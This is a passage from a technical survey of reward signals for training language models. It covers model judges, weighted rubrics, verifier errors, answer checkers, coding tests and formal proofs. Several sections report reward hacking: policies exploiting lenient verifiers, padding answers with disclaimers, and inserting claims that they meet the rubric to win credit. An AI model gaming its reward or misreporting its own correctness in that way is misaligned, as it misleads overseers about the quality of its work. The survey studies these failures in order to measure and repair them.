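Averaging hides much of the inconsistency. After Arena-Hard-Auto's procedure converted the verdicts into a ranking of chatbots, the criteria explained 99.8 per cent of the variation. This helps explain why the correlation for style was near-perfect in 2024 but the figures for individual verdicts were low in 2025. A ranking pools hundreds of verdicts on each chatbot, but a reward has to distinguish between individual answers.

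### More detailed guidelines

An obvious remedy is to explain the criteria more fully. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models on the resulting labels. Llama 3.1 70B scored answers using six prompts, and for each prompt the researchers trained a small Tülu 3 model on 30,000 pairs with direct preference optimisation. The simplest prompt asked Llama to score one answer at a time. The others showed two answers together, with or without general guidelines, a request for an explanation, and detailed guidelines for the particular task.

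The trained models were tested on five sets of tests. Model judges score three (MT-Bench, WildBench and Arena-Hard), while the other two (LiveBench and the Eurus suite) have answers that can be checked. Separating the results into these two groups changes what they suggest about detailed guidelines.

| Labelling prompt | All five tests | Marked by model judges | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
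| One answer, no guidelines | 43.5 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| Two answers, no guidelines | 41.5 | 41.6 | 41.3 |
| Two answers, general guidelines | 41.3 | 41.8 | 40.6 |
| Two answers, explanation | 41.8 | 42.4 | 40.9 |
| Two answers, general guidelines and explanation | 41.2 | 41.9 | 40.3 |
| Two answers, detailed guidelines and explanation | 40.3 | 40.1 | 40.7 |

Scoring one answer at a time gave the best results both on tests marked by model judges and on tests with checked answers. General guidelines and explanations made little difference. Replacing general guidelines with detailed ones lowered the overall score by 0.9 points, and He and colleagues suggest that a checklist restricts the judge too much. But the whole loss came from the tests marked by model judges, and the average on checked answers rose slightly. The detailed guidelines may have produced labels that matched those judges' ratings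 less closely, without making the trained model less capable. Language models also wrote the detailed guidelines, so the experiment did not test guidelines written by experts.

A more detailed prompt can also change which mistakes a judge makes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models 600 difficult questions, each with a chatbot's answer and the correct one, and asked whether the chatbot was right. The judges were correct 96.5 per cent of the time on average, and longer prompts barely changed that. However, wrong answers accepted as right made up 81.3 per cent of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4 per cent with the longest. A judge that makes 21 errors in 600 would therefore accept about 17 wrong answers with the shortest prompt and 11 with the longest. The researchers determined the correct verdicts partly from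 agreement among the judges, so these figures would not include an error that nearly all the judges shared.

The choice of judge had a larger effect than the wording. On questions where almost all the judges agreed, some models' few errors all came from accepting wrong answers, and others' all came from rejecting right ones. Detailed prompts brought judges' ratings of how toxic a sentence was closer to people's ratings, but made almost no difference to ratings of whether it was positive or negative. This fits the idea that guidance helps most where the criterion is open to interpretation.

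Even the rating scale can act as an unstated instruction. Judges rated sentences as more toxic on a scale from −3 to 3 than on the other scales, probably because they took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than the midpoint. For one design, changing only the scale shifted the average rating by 0.93 points on a seven-point range.

### A criterion for each comparison

Developers can also give the reward model itself a criterion with every pair of answers. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, built a dataset in which each example contains a criterion in ordinary language, a prompt, two answers and the preferred answer under that criterion. They give the reward model the criterion as an instruction and train it with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. An answer's score is then r(criterion, prompt, answer) rather than r(prompt, answer), so it can change with the criterion. For example, the long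 heartburn answer could win when the criterion is reassurance but lose when it is warning about dangerous medicines.

With the stated criterion as an input, labels made under different instructions no longer have to fit a single score. To produce enough examples, the researchers had GPT-4o write criteria for existing pairs of answers, each favouring one answer in the pair. Three other models then checked that the label followed from the criterion. The researchers added 69,000 such pairs to 248,000 ordinary ones. For testing, people wrote criteria and labelled 3,725 pairs involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects.

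The reward model that Jin and colleagues trained chose the preferred answer 73.7 per cent of the time when ties were excluded and 65.4 per cent when they were allowed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best commercial model they tested, reached 66.5 per cent with ties. They found that the examples with written criteria were crucial for getting the trained model to adjust its scores to the user's preference.

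Judging from written criteria may be harder in real use than in this test. The researchers discarded 23 per cent of the test examples because the criteria were invalid and then 15 per cent because the labellers disagreed. Some labellers may have disagreed because they read the same criterion differently. GPT-4o also wrote its criteria to fit a known pair of answers, whereas a developer has to write them before seeing what the policy will produce.

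### Consistency, cost and inspection

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that model judges repeated their own judgements more reliably than human experts did, and far more reliably than crowdworkers. This is evidence of reliability but does not establish validity, because several judges may share a preference for polished answers. In the same study, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges within a family, after adjustment for how they used the scale. Agreement among related models is therefore weaker evidence than the size of the panel suggests.

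Agreement with people bears more directly on validity. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tested model judges on narrow questions about whether a software specification met a requirement. A single model judgement matched a human reviewer 89.9 per cent of the time, and two human reviewers matched each other 89.6 per cent. Splitting a broad criterion into items may make such agreement easier. But Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that the human judgements may not be valid themselves. They also found that studies comparing models with the same human ratings of "fluency" had given the models different definitions, or none, so the model and human scores did not necessarily measure the same thing.

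The low cost of model judges does not directly affect the validity of their verdicts, because collecting more verdicts reduces only chance errors. The savings could pay for human checks, but according to an analysis cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, fewer than 8 per cent of language-generation studies using a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

The advantage most clearly relevant to validity is that developers can read and edit the criterion. Bai and colleagues observe that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, whereas a doctor could read a page of principles and notice that none mentions drug side effects. Reading shows only what the stated criterion leaves out, but editing can also reveal something about the criterion the judge actually applies. If developers add a sentence about dangerous medicines and the judge still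 prefers the answer that ignores the ibuprofen, the new sentence has not changed what decides that verdict.

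## Rubrics: scoring by a list of criteria

A rubric replaces one broad question with a list of narrower ones, usually written for a single prompt. A verifier model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines its verdicts into a reward. Developers use rubrics for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the whole answer. A rubric makes the weights explicit, whereas a judge giving one overall mark weights the criteria in its own way, but a worse answer can still get a higher total under a rubric.

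### The weighted score

Each criterion k has a weight w_k and a verdict g_k, which is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it does not. Positive weights are for things an answer should do, and negative weights are for things it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this reward:

R = [Σ w_k g_k (over positive weights) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (over negative weights)] / Σ |w_k|

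The score ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a small child, and the rubric has five criteria of equal weight.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | No | Yes |
| Says how long to wait between doses | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about other products containing the same drug | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to call a doctor | Yes | No |
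| Uses plain language | Yes | No |
| Reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Answer A, which gives the wrong dose, scores higher even though every verdict is correct and the rubric includes the dose. This happens because, under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting easy ones. If these are the only two answers in the group, their average score is 0.7, so training makes A more likely.

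Giving the dose more weight helps only in some cases. With a weight of 3, B scores 0.71 and A scores 0.57, but an answer that gives the right dose and meets no other criterion scores 0.43, which is below A. To put every answer with the right dose ahead of A, the dose needs more weight than the other four criteria combined. If a rubric has two essential criteria, they cannot each outweigh all the others combined.

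### Credit for criteria an answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues study two other faults. Verifier failure occurs when the verifier marks a criterion as met although the answer does not meet it. A rubric-design limitation is a form of criterion deficiency in which the rubric omits something that matters, even if the verdicts are right.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics written by language models. In each field, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. To calculate a reference reward, a panel of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1 per cent of verdicts in both fields. The weak one agreed on 82.9 per cent in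 medicine and 75.8 per cent in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified criteria that the training verifier had rejected at the previous check but now accepted. They then calculated how much of this new credit the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject 39 of them, the rate is 39 per cent. Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. The proxy reward rose sharply while the reference reward levelled off. Under the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. When the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters instead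 of 7 billion, the rate under the weak medical verifier again began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The 65 per cent rate applies only to new credit, not to the total reward. It could rise because genuine improvements run out while the verifier's errors continue. However, results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, suggest that the policy did get worse. Under the weak verifier, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

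Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to explain and sort 53,447 wrong credits. They fell into three kinds, illustrated here with the heartburn case.

| Kind of wrong credit | Share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit treated as full | 36.0% | The criterion requires advice to stop taking ibuprofen and a reason, but the answer gives no reason |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning that ibuprofen can damage the stomach, but the answer only suggests reviewing his medicines |
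| Related content treated as the required content | 29.4% | The criterion requires black stools as a reason to go to hospital, but the answer mentions "changes in digestion" |

The weak verifier produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested more directly whether models give credit for missing content. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that satisfied it, leaving generic statements in place. GPT-4o mini still credited the criterion in 82.0 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8 per cent.

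Policies can also learn to claim that they have met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a science policy that first learned from answers written to satisfy the rubric, then trained on the rubric reward. By step 600, 75.2 per cent of its answers contained phrases that referred to the rubric or described the answer as correct or properly structured. When the researchers had the same judge regrade those answers and told it not to give credit for such claims alone, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

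### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether wrong verdicts were the only problem, in which case a better verifier would be enough. They compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier against the starting model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without the rubric.

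The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that rewarded the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature made up 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight, and criteria that required the answer to be correct or to avoid something made up only 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent.

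Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. This suggests errors increased mainly because the answers made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe these results as correlations and do not claim to have proved that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline.

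They also propose a way to monitor training without a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. This "self-internalization gap" shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers unaided. It tracked the reference reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and indicated when to stop training with the weak verifier. But it cannot detect what a rubric omits. With the strong verifier in medicine, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

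The reference panel also consists of language models, so its verdicts are not ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues compared graders with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, and the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts (macro-F1). The strong verifier scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the weak verifier scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel was not clearly more accurate than the strong verifier, so some of the credit counted as wrong under that verifier may have been right.

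The judges "without the rubric" still had written criteria. Their prompt included instructions to rate the five separate qualities in the table, pay special attention to false claims, and prefer a short accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. The 78.4 per cent figure shows that the trained model lost under a different written standard, which is probably closer to the intended target but is not the target itself.

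Separate experiments give some idea of how much this wording matters. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model on medical rubrics and used the same judging instructions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The trained model won 3.1 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, which supports the original finding. But a model trained with one of their alternative rewards won 20.7 per cent under those instructions and 88.6 per cent under another set.

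The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, where 22.5 per cent of the rubric weight concerns errors and things to avoid. Most judges with the rubric favoured the trained model, and most without it went against the model, on 33.0 per cent of the prompts where both sets of judges had a majority preference. The corresponding figure for the original prompts was 70.4 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration only once.

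### Grouping criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the decline to the weighted sum. The paper evaluates medical policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its "coverage" score uses detailed criteria for each conversation. Its "appropriateness" score uses physician-written criteria for whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

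Their method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the fever example, suppose the first three criteria form one group and the last two form another. Answer A now scores 0.4, because its wrong dose loses it the whole first group, and B scores 0.6. But the scores depend on the grouping: if the warning about other products moves to the second group, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4.

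ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that includes a failure clause. A response that meets the clause, for example by delaying urgent care, gets no credit for that group. The researchers compared ProRubric with several other rewards using Qwen3-4B, another small open model.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
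| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with critical criteria tripled in weight | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Neither the larger weights nor the shorter answers made much difference. Giving one overall mark for the full list worked about as well as ProRubric, so an all-or-nothing rule is not essential. None of the three rewards that helped gave separate credit for each criterion.

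Before any training, the researchers also edited the starting model's answers to see how each edit changed the score under each reward. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Under ProRubric, the gain and the loss were both 2.2 points.

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, so the trained model still scored well below the starting model. ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying another, and extra material can still raise the score. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the starting model. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

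These results also depend on model judges. DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured appropriateness and wrote ProRubric's groups, although having another model write the groups changed the score by less than two points. When judges compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model to the weighted-sum policy in 1.2 per cent of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the starting model in 90.3 per cent. In medicine, both judges preferred the starting model.

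In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found a similar pattern, in which the total rubric score rose while some of its parts fell. To address this, they compare answers within each part separately before combining the results.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric lets a policy learn a shortcut that earns credit at every training step, such as opening each answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well organised". In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make such shortcuts less reliable by removing a random share of the criteria at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

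GPT-4o mini served as the verifier for training models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored them on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest medical policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72 per cent.

| Average over steps 400–600, largest model | No dropout | About 50% dropped |
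|---|---|---|
| Medicine, stronger judge's score | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, criteria credited only by the training verifier | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Science, stronger judge's score | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science, criteria credited only by the training verifier | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. After its peak, the science policy's score fell by 16.4 points with dropout and 21.5 without. Dropping about 60 per cent of the criteria produced slightly worse medical results than dropping none. A different method, which gave more weight to criteria that separated the answers well, did even worse, at 27.0. Dropping similarly worded criteria together improved the results further, because no duplicate remained to reward the same shortcut.

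This remedy targets verifier failure and does little about compensation. There are ten ways to keep three of the five criteria in the fever example, and Answer A wins in five of them, ties in four and loses in one. The experiment also doesn't test for omissions, because the stronger judge graded against rubrics too.

### Adapting rubrics to the policy's answers

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric changes both the verifier's task and the wording of the criteria during training. The verifier gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three, so an answer that omits a required warning should get no credit for that criterion even if the verifier scores satisfaction too high.

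In MetaRubric, a language model uses the policy's recent answers to find and rewrite unclear criteria between stages of training. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent. The criterion "considers the patient's location" is meant to require the policy to ask where the patient lives, but the verifier gives credit to an answer that only mentions that guidelines vary by region. Rewording the criterion as "asks for the patient's location" makes that mistake less likely. MetaRubric accepts a revision only if it brings verdicts on other answers closer to a reference panel's and a separate review finds that the original requirement has not changed. It also gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop optional criteria from outweighing essential ones.

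Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, was 72.4 per cent after ordinary rubric training and 78.4 per cent with MetaRubric. Its accuracy score on HealthBench's hardest conversations rose from 10.56 to 13.02. Freezing the wording and weights lowered the HealthBench score by 3.17 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.22. But another training algorithm, Dr. GRPO, reached 13.28 without MetaRubric, and Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once.

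A new model trained on the final version of the rewritten rubric scored 9.04, below the 10.56 from ordinary training. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of revisions matters, because criteria suited to the errors a policy makes late in training may not help at the start.

Revisions must preserve the original requirements, so they cannot add a missing one. MetaRubric partly compensates by reducing the reward for unsupported claims, irrelevance and padding anywhere in an answer. Ryu and colleagues tested a method that does add criteria during training, by comparing the policy's answers with the starting model's. It raised the win rate against the starting model from 3.1 to only 10.6 per cent.

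### Repairing rubrics before training

Developers can also look for omissions in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one language model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric. They keep the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

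In the simplest example, an answer to "What is the capital of France?" correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the city's name gives this answer full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which the better one was known. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.11 per cent of the time, the best competing method 73.97 per cent and the repaired rubrics 77.09 per cent. When a model described possible defects without writing a bad answer, accuracy was only 71.69 per cent. On one set of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so longer rubrics do not explain the gain.

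Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark rose from 15.62 to 24.34 per cent, compared with 22.84 per cent for the best competing method. Model judges decided these comparisons too, and errors by the model that confirms defects can end up in the rubric.

The search for bad answers considers only those with full marks, so it can miss answers that make up for a failed criterion with points on others. In the fever example, answer A fails the dose criterion, so it would not trigger a repair even though it still beats B.

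Human experts can look for omissions by working out what the user wants before writing criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help improving their Spanish but fluently summarises an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A literal rubric could reward lists of beginner vocabulary. The paper's rubric writers first read several model answers and restate the user's purpose in their own words, then write criteria for that purpose.

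### Penalising unnecessary and false content

No list can name every false or irrelevant statement a policy might add. Ryu and colleagues therefore judge each sentence as well as each criterion. Their reward, FORK, combines the usual rubric score, which they call recall, with precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct:

FORK reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

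An answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.25 scores 0.38, while one with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9 scores 0.72. Another version of the formula gives recall more weight.

On medical prompts, FORK raised the win rate against the starting model from 3.1 to 68.0 per cent and cut the average answer from 9,195 to 3,533 characters. Rubric coverage fell slightly, from 35.7 to 32.5 per cent. Adding two general criteria to the rubric, for necessity and factual correctness, gave a win rate of only 4.3 per cent, probably because answers could make up for failing them by meeting other criteria. Giving more weight to criteria about things to avoid gave a win rate of 8.5 per cent. Some of FORK's advantage is expected because the judging instructions also reward conciseness and factual correctness.

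FORK still depends on the rubric, because it counts a sentence as necessary only if the sentence helps to meet at least one criterion. If the rubric for the heartburn question does not mention ibuprofen, a correct warning about it may count as unnecessary and lower the reward.

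## Automatic checkers for answers, code and proofs

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a rubric because a program can compare the policy's answer with a known one, run its code against tests or check its proof. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of the errors that such verifiers make. They describe these errors using the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that it rejects. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, they report that a rule-based verifier had no false positives and 10.4 per cent false negatives. A language model checking answers to the same problems had 33.6 per cent false positives and 16.2 per cent false negatives.

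Gupta and Joshi argue that whether a checker is too strict or too lenient depends on what it compares and who built it, rather than on whether it uses rules or a model.

### Matching an answer to the key

An answer checker extracts the final answer from the policy's output, normalises it by removing differences that should not matter, such as spaces, and tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer. The test may compare text, numbers or algebraic expressions. If the reference is 1/2 and the policy outputs 0.5, the answer fails a text comparison but passes a numerical one.

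In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checker configurations without needing anyone to grade answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or converting a fraction to a decimal, so any checker that rejects a rewrite must be wrong.

| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
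| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | No verdict returned |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The last two rows are the same software with different settings, one for LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics) and one for plain expressions. The two settings disagreed on 49.9 per cent of the rewrites. With the LaTeX setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0 per cent of the failures, so most of the errors had little to do with difficult mathematics. With the plain-expression setting, the software was right about every rewrite it judged, but it crashed or ran out of time on the other 12.7 per cent. Developers would fix crashes and timeouts differently from wrong rejections, but a policy loses its reward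 in both cases if the training program treats a missing verdict as a fail.

These percentages do not predict how often a policy loses reward for a right answer, because policies produce some kinds of rewrite more often than others. Xin also invented 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare notation. Without them, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3 per cent.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on model-written answers. They measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts. On four mathematics datasets, precision was at least 0.99 and recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. On general science questions, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58. In one mathematics example, the checker rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4, which is the same angle. Recall was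 also lower on answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a larger figure in *TinyV*. They had two language models review 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5 per cent of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found only one mistake. The wrong rejections usually came from words in the answer or the key, formatting, or differences of notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

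This is a share of rejections, which can differ greatly from the false-negative rate. Suppose a policy gets 800 of 1,000 problems right and the checker has a recall of 0.86. If the checker rejects all 200 wrong answers, it also rejects 112 right ones, so 36 per cent of its rejections are mistakes although its false-negative rate is 14 per cent.

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, because a right answer can take many forms and a programmer foresees only some of them. They make fewer errors in the other direction because removing spaces or simplifying a fraction rarely turns a wrong answer into the right one. Loosening the rules leads to false positives. Xin's second configuration treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01 per cent. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every one it judged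 when the reference was 10,000 or more. That tolerance makes sense for a measured distance but not for an exact count. If a question asks how many ways eight guests can be seated, the answer is 40,320, but the checker would also accept 40,321.

### Wrong reference answers

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which answers were right, and told it to compare each one with the reference answer rather than solve the problem. The high precision they found therefore does not show that the accepted answers solve the problems. If a reference answer is wrong, a checker that compares answers with it perfectly will reject the right answer and reward any policy that makes the same mistake.

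The two models Xu and colleagues used happened to find three questions with wrong reference answers, but the researchers were not searching systematically. Gupta and Joshi report much higher error rates from other datasets. One study put the rate at about 20 per cent for PRM800K, a set of labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions. Another found errors in 62 per cent of a sample of questions that ask for a database query. The same researchers also collected model answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4 per cent were right, either because the reference was incomplete or because the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

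### Running the tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result, so a program that passes its tests may still fail on other inputs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give the example of a function that should return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them into a data type that does not preserve order. It passed every test for this problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, but failed when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

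Liu and colleagues increased the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 764. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT overtook it. The researchers ran reference solutions to find the expected result for each new input, so they had to check those solutions too, and they found defects in 18 of them (11 per cent). One was meant to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, a mistake that none of the original tests had exposed.

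A correct program can fail additional tests because the tests themselves can be faulty. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105. Before training, 15.30 per cent of the model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Zhang then trained the model on the original tests and audited all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the extended tests. Only 47.57 per cent were verifiably wrong. In most of the other cases, the extended tests rejected correct code, used inputs the task did not allow, required a convention the task did not state, or timed out.

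For two other models, wrong programs accounted for 45.37 and 62.78 per cent of the failures on the extended tests. The estimate for the first model had started at 68.84 per cent and fallen as Zhang's audit rules covered more faults in the tests. Counting every failure as a wrong program would therefore have given roughly twice the real number for two of the three models.

### Tests from real software projects

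SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a fault and writes a patch (a change to the code) that must pass tests the project's developers wrote. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that 7.8 per cent of passing patches from three systems were wrong. Later studies checked patches more thoroughly and found more errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that adds tests for code the original tests never ran, then writes plausible wrong patches and adds tests to catch them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20 per cent. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a figure of 26.8 per cent, using new tests designed to distinguish each patch from the developers' own.

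The last figure counts any difference from the developers' patch as an error, but a description of a fault may allow several fixes that behave differently in other respects. Before its main evaluation, SWE-ABS found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the developers' patch, and revised or removed those tests.

The original tests have the same weakness. *SWE-ABS* assumes that every correct patch must pass them, but OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* contradicts this. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct patches. OpenAI chose these tasks because models failed them, so the percentage does not apply to the whole set. But the faulty tasks, about 82 in number, make up at least 16 per cent of the full 500.

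OpenAI encouraged developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise*). It later withdrew its endorsement after finding that roughly 30 per cent of the new tasks were flawed too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A separate project repaired 102 of the 731 public tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that 75 of those repairs were needed because the tests were too narrow, for example requiring specific wording or ordering that the task never mentioned.

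These audits count faulty tasks, so they do not measure what share of rejected patches were correct. A task with an overly narrow test can also receive many incorrect patches.

### Proving the formal statement

A proof can cover every possible case, whereas tests cover only some. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small core program called the kernel verifies each step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is proved. But a person or a language model has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel does not check whether the translation is accurate.

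*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes several ways a translation can go wrong. One problem is to prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal, but the formal version omits the second part. An early version of another contained contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a policy could prove the theorem without solving the problem. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and also defines division by zero as 0, so a formula that looks right may state something else.

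The researchers ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five problem sets, about 10,300 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as a division where nothing rules out a divisor of zero. The total is not an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems and one problem can trigger several warnings. A machine-checked certificate confirmed the fault for 398 findings, more than half of them from one set, ProverBench.

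Some faults in a problem's statement make the problem easier, and others make it impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that could not be proved as written. Two models had solved none of them, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tested models on a set in which other researchers had repaired statements that were too weak, and pass rates fell. When a set contains both kinds of fault, their effects on the overall pass rate can partly cancel out, so the rate may look reasonable even though many individual verdicts do not reflect the intended problem.

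Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the formal version of Problem 124 from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had in mind, and nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

Language models can help find such mistakes, but people still need to review the results. On 92 problems with known faults and corrections, GPT-5.2 detected 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were right. Automatic translation carries the same risk. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into Lean before trying to prove them, and 84.5 per cent of the answers it accepts are correct.

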